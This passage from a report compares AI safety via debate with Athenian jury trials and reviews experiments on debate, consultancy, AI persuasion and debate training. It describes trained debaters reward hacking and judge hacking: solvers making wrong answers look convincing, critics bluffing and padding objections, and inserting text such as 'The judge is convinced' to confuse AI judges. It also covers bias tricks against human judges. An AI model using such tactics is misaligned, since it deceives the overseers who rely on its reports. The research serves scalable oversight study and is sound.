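Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so it worked about equally well for judges with opposite beliefs. That is more encouraging than a result that depended on the judges already trusting scientists. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate had a larger advantage over consultancy for the first group (15.2 points) than for the sceptics (4.7), but the advantages differ because consultancy harmed the first group and helped the sceptics.

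Their consultancy results also show that a lone adviser can mislead judges who start out right. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, these judges gave up the right one about half the time. Judges who started out wrong accepted a consultant's correction about three-quarters of the time. The judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to make up for an adviser who was wrong half the time.

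Debate also gave judges a more accurate sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Someone who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so those who had listened to one adviser would have scored better by always saying "50 per cent".

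Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o, giving each copy the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the people. These model judges were right 77.3 per cent of the time when the debaters had no information about the judge, and 78.5 per cent when the debaters had the judge's profile and could adapt their arguments to it. GPT-4o judges without a profile were right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the human judges.

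Knowing the judge's beliefs did not help the liar, perhaps because both debaters had the same information and the honest one could adapt too. There was reason to fear it would, since Athenian speechwriters worked hard to fit their arguments to what jurors already believed. But this result comes only from model judges, because the human judges never faced debaters who knew their beliefs. With or without a profile, the model agreed with the human verdict in only about two-thirds of debates, though it was more accurate than the people it was supposed to imitate.

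### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems could move people's opinions when no opponent argued back. The four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Participants did not know which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political conversation.

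The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI system that had beaten them, they were still about four points behind the AI.

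The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' pace and length, the gap with the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

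In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system increased donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

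These conversations resemble consultancy more than debate, because no opponent could correct a false claim or mention what the AI system had left out. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how far participants' opinions moved, rather than how accurate they were. A participant who moved ten points towards a policy may have learned something true about it, so a large shift is not necessarily a mistake. In an AI debate, both sides could be equally persuasive, and the judge's choice might then depend more on the quality of their cases.

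The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05), which is still a warning for AI debate. People who cannot spot false claims need an opponent to point them out, and an opponent may struggle to answer 37 claims in one conversation. Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words a turn kept this problem small. Letting both sides speak also does not guarantee that the judge will listen to both, as Apollodorus complained after his suit against Phormio.

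### What happens when the debaters train

AI debate is meant to be a training method, so it matters how debaters behave after learning from many thousands of verdicts. Kenton and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tested this with difficult mathematics problems. One copy of a model wrote a solution, a second copy argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. Each debater's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training then adjusted the model to earn more reward in both roles.

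The researchers used the correct answers only to check the results, not in this training. They also trained a solver without a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to make wrong solutions look convincing to the judge. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted. It was also judge hacking, because the reward came from a judge's errors.

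With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point improvement, because when the answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop the training there.

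The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but a short objection may not be enough to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic mixed sound objections with quibbles, and it often bluffed against a deliberately weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the debaters. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

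They also tried using the correct answers to reward a critic only for convincing the judge of the truth. This critic improved slowly. A critic trained only to say whether solutions were correct learned to do that well, so convincing the judge was evidently harder than recognizing a correct solution.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge. A weaker AI model judged a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, and the critic could agree or disagree with each answer. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

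With so few pairs, this explanation is only a hypothesis. If it also applies to people, a human judge must be able to check at least some of what the debaters say. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing. But Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply helped when they had weakened the judge, so the value of a reply may depend on how much the judge can work out alone.

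Neither experiment used human judges. Carro's and Rahman's human judges faced debaters that had not been trained to beat them. These experiments cannot rule out that a debater trained on human verdicts would find weaknesses in the judges that an untrained one would miss.

### Questions without a known answer

All the accuracy figures depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. Carro and colleagues say they avoided politically divisive topics because these often have no objective answer. An experiment on such a topic could show whether a debate changed the judges' minds, but the change would not necessarily be an improvement. The team plans a separate study of these topics, which would need different measures, such as bias and fairness.

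The claims in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were controversial but factual. Scientific papers can settle whether a cloth mask blocks fewer particles than a surgical one, but not whether a government should make people wear either. Hackenburg and colleagues did ask about policies, but they recorded only how far people moved towards a position the researchers had assigned. Kenton and colleagues expect that an AI judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive or flattering one when the question is about values.

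Debate might still help settle the facts behind such questions, for example what Eve, the job applicant in Irving and colleagues' example, did during the gap in her employment. Researchers could not mark the rest of the judge's decision right or wrong, but they could check whether judges treat similar applicants alike, or whether a verdict changes when the debaters swap places. None of these experiments included either check on questions of value.

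## Which Athenian lessons carry over to AI debate

The argument for letting a large panel chosen by lot judge AI debates has three premises: such panels resist corruption, laypeople can pick the better of two opposed cases, and AI debate resembles the Athenian trial in the respects that matter. Athens is good evidence for the first premise. But the Athenians built their defences mainly to stop litigants from bribing jurors, which an AI debater doesn't need to do.

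### Corruption without money

A briber had to find out who would vote and then give them a reason to vote his way. An AI debater that knows about the judge can do something similar without paying anyone, by adapting its argument to suit them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied debates on questions with no correct answer. The experimenters gave AI judges personas, including a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The debaters tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the side they had favoured beforehand. Penalties for judges would not prevent this, because a judge does nothing wrong by hearing an argument that matches their beliefs.

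It is less clear that such flattery makes verdicts worse. When both debaters had a profile of an AI judge, Rahman and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. Still, hiding the judge is easy, and AI debate could do it more thoroughly than Athens did. An Athenian speaker could see his jurors and hear them shout, but two AI systems can finish a debate before anyone chooses the judge, so they have nobody in particular to adapt to. The judge then can't ask questions, though, which are sometimes the best way to find the gap in a case.

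Secret votes would offer less protection in AI debate than they did in Athens. If nobody tells the debaters how each judge voted, they can't learn which kinds of people fall for which arguments. But the overall result can't be secret, because it determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each debater by its share of eight votes, so a debater that went from two votes to three learned that it was improving even though it still lost. Rewarding only the majority's choice would reveal less but would also slow an honest debater's learning.

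All these precautions fail if nearly everyone in the pool has the same weakness, because the debater then doesn't need to know who will judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four tricks that might work on almost anyone. They made 68 debates from four detective stories. In each debate, two AI debaters accused different suspects and kept to the facts of the story. In 64 of the debates, one side used a trick. It placed information to set the judge's first impression, reasoned fallaciously, used jargon or made its case longer. The side accusing the real culprit used the trick in half of these debates, and the other side used it in the rest.

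Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The debaters knew nothing about the individual judges. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates in which the trick had already changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. The study was also too small to show that any one of the four tricks worked by itself.

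A random draw of judges would still help in two ways. First, debaters would have to use arguments that work on most of the pool, and researchers would be more likely to notice these arguments because they would turn up in many debates. Second, a public lottery would make it difficult for a company running a debate about values to choose a panel likely to give the answer it wanted. The Athenian record supports the second benefit more strongly, since the Athenians also used the lot to stop officials from arranging who judged a case. Both points are this report's own inferences, not findings from the research on debate.

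AI judges also face tampering that resembles stuffing the urn more than persuasion. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against a deliberately weakened AI judge, with no opposing critic. The solver's tricks included impersonation and comments such as "The judge is convinced". A person is unlikely to mistake a debater's statement for their own verdict, but an AI judge receives both the instructions and the debate as text, and may confuse the two. The Athenians kept speeches and ballots physically separate, and AI debate needs some equivalent separation.

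### Errors that debaters can find

Laypeople don't have to be right every time for debate to work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describe how a developer might one day argue that a system trained by debate is safe (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). They expect a judge's random errors to average out during training. If a judge wrongly rejects the honest side one time in ten, at random, honesty still earns more reward than lying.

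A systematic error is much more dangerous, because a debater can learn to exploit it. If judges always accept a certain statistical fallacy, a liar who uses it will keep winning, and training will reward the liar for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people's existing beliefs can produce such errors when they check the work of a more capable AI system.

In many versions of AI debate, the debaters also influence which question the judge answers, because they narrow the dispute step by step, as in the example of counting primes. A dishonest debater can therefore try to steer the debate towards a question that people usually get wrong.

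*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a rule to make this harder. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions with answers of his choice, as long as the set is no more than ε of the total. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions.

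For example, suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 5 per cent. Alice claims that the answer to at least 60 of them is yes, and people answer yes to 70. Bob can change five answers, which leaves 65, so Alice wins. But if her claim depends on a single question, Bob can change that answer and win, so the rule that protects against errors also rejects some true claims.

Irving points out a serious difficulty in deciding which questions to count when measuring the fraction that people get wrong. Even if people are wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, that is 10,000 errors in a million questions, and trained debaters might bring up almost no other questions. We could instead count only the questions that debaters put to the judge, but nobody can assume that people are right about 99 per cent of those.

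In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε for questions whose answers nobody can check. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes have a team of experts spend much longer on a question and see how often ordinary judges were wrong. Alternatively, he said, they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It sets the protection at the highest level that still allows useful progress, which may not be enough.

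Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single fraction is too simple a description of human error, because a tired judge's mistakes are mostly random while a manipulated judge's are predictable. If he is right, an error rate measured with harmless debaters will underestimate how often judges err when debaters have learned to manipulate them.

### Five hundred and one judges

Athens guarded against unreliable jurors by seating several hundred on each jury. Konstantinos Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, suggested a similar remedy for AI debate in a February talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*. He argued that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge the debate. He called this only a partial remedy. It helps when the judges' errors are largely unrelated, but when they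 share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

In a simple example made up for this report, the members of a panel vote independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time. A dishonest debater then finds an argument that lowers each judge's chance to 45 per cent.

| Judges on the panel | Chance of a right majority before | Chance of a right majority after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
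| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 501 | 99% | 1% |

The argument changes a single judge's verdict only one time in ten, but it turns a panel of 501 from almost always right to almost always wrong. A change of this size is realistic, since the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured would lower each judge's chance of being right from 55 to 46.4 per cent. A majority of 501 such judges would be wrong about 95 per cent of the time.

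An argument can mislead a jury without working on every judge. If it lowered the accuracy of a quarter of the 501 judges, the majority would still be right about 87 per cent of the time. That would fall to 50 per cent if it worked on half of them, and to 13 per cent if it worked on three-quarters. A varied panel therefore protects only against weaknesses that fewer than half its members have. The Athenian lot could not provide that variety if the volunteers were too alike, and a lottery among online workers would have the same problem.

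The example also assumes that judges err independently, which people reading the same debate may not do. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for the effect. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *e*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's error rate is

*e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

The variance shrinks as the panel grows if *ρ* is zero, but if *ρ* is 1, every judge makes the same mistakes and the panel is no better than a single judge. Even when *ρ* is only 0.1, a panel of 501 has the same variance as about 10 independent judges. If each judge on that panel is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority has about a 62 per cent chance of being right under one common model of correlated votes, compared with 99 per cent if the judges were independent.

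*SLMJury* found this effect when it formed all ten possible panels of three from its top five judges. The best panel was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61 per cent of the time against 89.55 per cent), because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

Carro and colleagues saw the same thing in panels of copies of one AI model. When most members held the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error and a larger panel did not help. They note that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) had predicted this. That paper also argues that a panel must withstand the most misleading claim a debater could reach, not just a typical one. Carro and colleagues did not test this because they assigned their debaters fixed statements. Their groups of human judges had at most four members, too few to show how far people in a large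 group would make the same errors.

The same arithmetic may be harmless on a question of values. If 55 per cent of citizens think that a job applicant's promise should outweigh experience, most members of a random panel of 501 will vote that way about 99 per cent of the time. The panel's verdict has authority because it fairly reflects what most citizens think. But no one can tell from the count alone whether the majority voted according to its values or was tricked.

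The work at UK AISI mostly avoids this problem. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgments. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* assumes that people could in theory know the quality of an AI system's output. Swapping the speaking order would still be a useful check on questions of value, because a verdict that changes with the order can't depend only on what the judges value. Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Each of their four stories had a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the stories themselves.

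### Speechwriters and trained debaters

*Arguing for the truth*, a post by a lawyer who experiments with AI debate, compares AI debate with litigation before a judge or jury. The comparison with Athens in this table is this report's own.

| | Athenian trial | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| How advocates learned | From the verdicts of one career | From very many verdicts, with repeated attempts at the same question |
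| Skill of the two sides | Often unequal, and partly a matter of money | Usually two copies of one model |
| Effect of the verdict | It settled the case | It adjusts the system, and developers can check and revise it |
| Ties between advocates and voters | Usually the same city | None |

An Athenian speechwriter who wrote twenty speeches a year for thirty years (the figures are invented) would have learned from 600 verdicts, but he could never find out how a different speech would have done before the same jury. An AI debater in training can argue one case many times and learn which version wins. If a model that predicts human verdicts replaces the human judges, the number of verdicts is limited only by computing power. Athenian jurors therefore never faced anyone with as much practice at persuading them as a trained AI debater could have, so the survival of their courts despite speechwriters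 is weak evidence that human judges would cope with such debaters.

The honest debater gets the same practice, and matched copies remove one of the worst inequalities in Athens, where Phormio could get help from Demosthenes and a poor man might get none. But equal skill doesn't give the truth an advantage. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which one person honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each.

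The dishonest debater often won by ignoring questions or pretending not to understand them, and by keeping the discussion away from the weak parts of his case. When the rules forced him to defend a specific claim, he reinterpreted his earlier words. Barnes and colleagues responded by letting each debater question several copies of the opponent who couldn't communicate with one another. A liar then had to either work out every detail in advance, which exposed the flaw in his argument, or risk contradicting himself. They could only approximate this with human debaters, but developers can copy an AI system exactly. A litigant in Athens could question his opponent only once, in front of the jury.

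Using two copies of one model also has a disadvantage, because both are likely to miss the same flaws, whereas rival speechwriters at least had different experience. A dishonest debater can offer an argument so large that neither side can find the flaw in it, even if both know there is one. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show what was wrong with it. In a newer design, prover-estimator debate, one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. It is meant to stop debaters from winning with flaws no one can find, but UK AISI's agenda describes it as untested in experiments.

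Developers can also correct mistakes, whereas an Athenian court's verdict was final. They can ask experts to re-examine a sample of verdicts, discard the bad ones and retrain the system. Buhl and colleagues would continue training after release, with every answer or action subject to debate. They think this is enough only where a few mistakes can do little damage. If one bad decision costs at most £10 and developers retrain the system after every 100 decisions, the loss before the next correction is at most £1,000. If a single decision can be disastrous, even retraining after every decision would be too slow.

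Corrections may come too late. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human judgment of some AI safety research is systematically flawed, and that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Auditors can miss the error too if they share the original judges' blind spots. Being able to revise a verdict is therefore an advantage over Athens only if someone can recognise that the verdict was wrong.

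Athenian litigants also usually had to live among the people they had tried to persuade. A man who lied about well-known events risked his reputation, and a false witness risked a lawsuit. An AI debater does not live among its judges, and only its training gives it a reason to care what happens after the verdict. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue more generally in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems are not bound by the norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to rely on other people. This is one of the strongest objections to using Athens as a precedent, because some of the pressure on speakers to be honest came from outside the court.

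A shared community also had drawbacks. Epicrates expected his jurors to dislike Athenogenes for being an Egyptian, and litigants brought old feuds into court. An AI debater has no feuds, but it can still appeal to the judge's prejudices if that helps it win. Developers would have to create substitutes for the restraints that city life placed on litigants, such as recording false statements and penalising them in later training.

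### What AI debate could borrow

Evidence supports equal speaking time, at least as equal length limits. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained won by writing at great length until they restricted it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, longer arguments had the largest estimated effect of the four tricks, at 11.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. Very tight limits, however, can help the dishonest debater. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters per argument and found that this was too little space for debaters to refer precisely to unfamiliar ideas.

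The Athenian order of speaking is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues' judges seemed to favour whoever spoke first, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found an advantage for the second speaker with AI judges. The direction may depend on the judge or the format, but either effect is unwelcome. Barnes and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time. Carro and colleagues did too, and also swapped the order in which judges read the arguments. An Athenian court could not have done either, because the two men spoke aloud.

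There is no evidence on whether penalties for baseless claims would work in AI debate. A direct copy of the one-fifth rule would give a debater an extra penalty if it won less than a fifth of the votes. An honest debater would then be penalized whenever more than four-fifths of the judges shared an error, so training would discourage honesty where the judges were most mistaken. It would be safer to penalize a specific claim that someone has shown to be false. Buhl and colleagues suggest another approach, letting debaters block certain types of claim that people are likely to misjudge. No experiment with human judges supports either idea.

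Athenian jurors also had to choose between the two sides' proposed penalties, which in theory rewarded moderation. Most AI debates give the judge two options, but the experimenters usually choose those options. Carro, Rahman and Liu each gave one side the right answer and the other a wrong one, so their results can't show whether competition would lead debaters to propose better answers. On a question such as how large a fine should be, two debaters free to choose their own figures might move towards what the judges think reasonable. If the judges share a bias, the debaters' figures would move towards that bias. An experiment could test this fairly easily by comparing the debaters' figures with those a separate panel chose after long study.

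The evidence on voting without discussion is mixed but mildly favourable. Discussion did not help the human groups that Carro and colleagues tested. In their panels of three copies of one AI model, discussion mostly produced conformity. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2 per cent. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. However, more varied AI panels gained from discussion, and UK AISI's agenda cites research in which it greatly improved a group's accuracy. A sensible compromise is to record everyone's vote before and after discussion, so that researchers can see whether it helped.

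Copying the Athenian practice of leaving people to judge without guidance looks unwise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only 30 per cent of the people who read a manipulated debate could tell which side had used manipulation. Of those who could, 48 per cent voted for that side, compared with 63 per cent of those who couldn't. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Better reasoners may have been more likely to look at the evidence, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to do so would help. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists, which have made professional judges' decisions more consistent. Consistency alone would not be enough for AI debate, because a checklist could also lead every judge to overlook the same thing.
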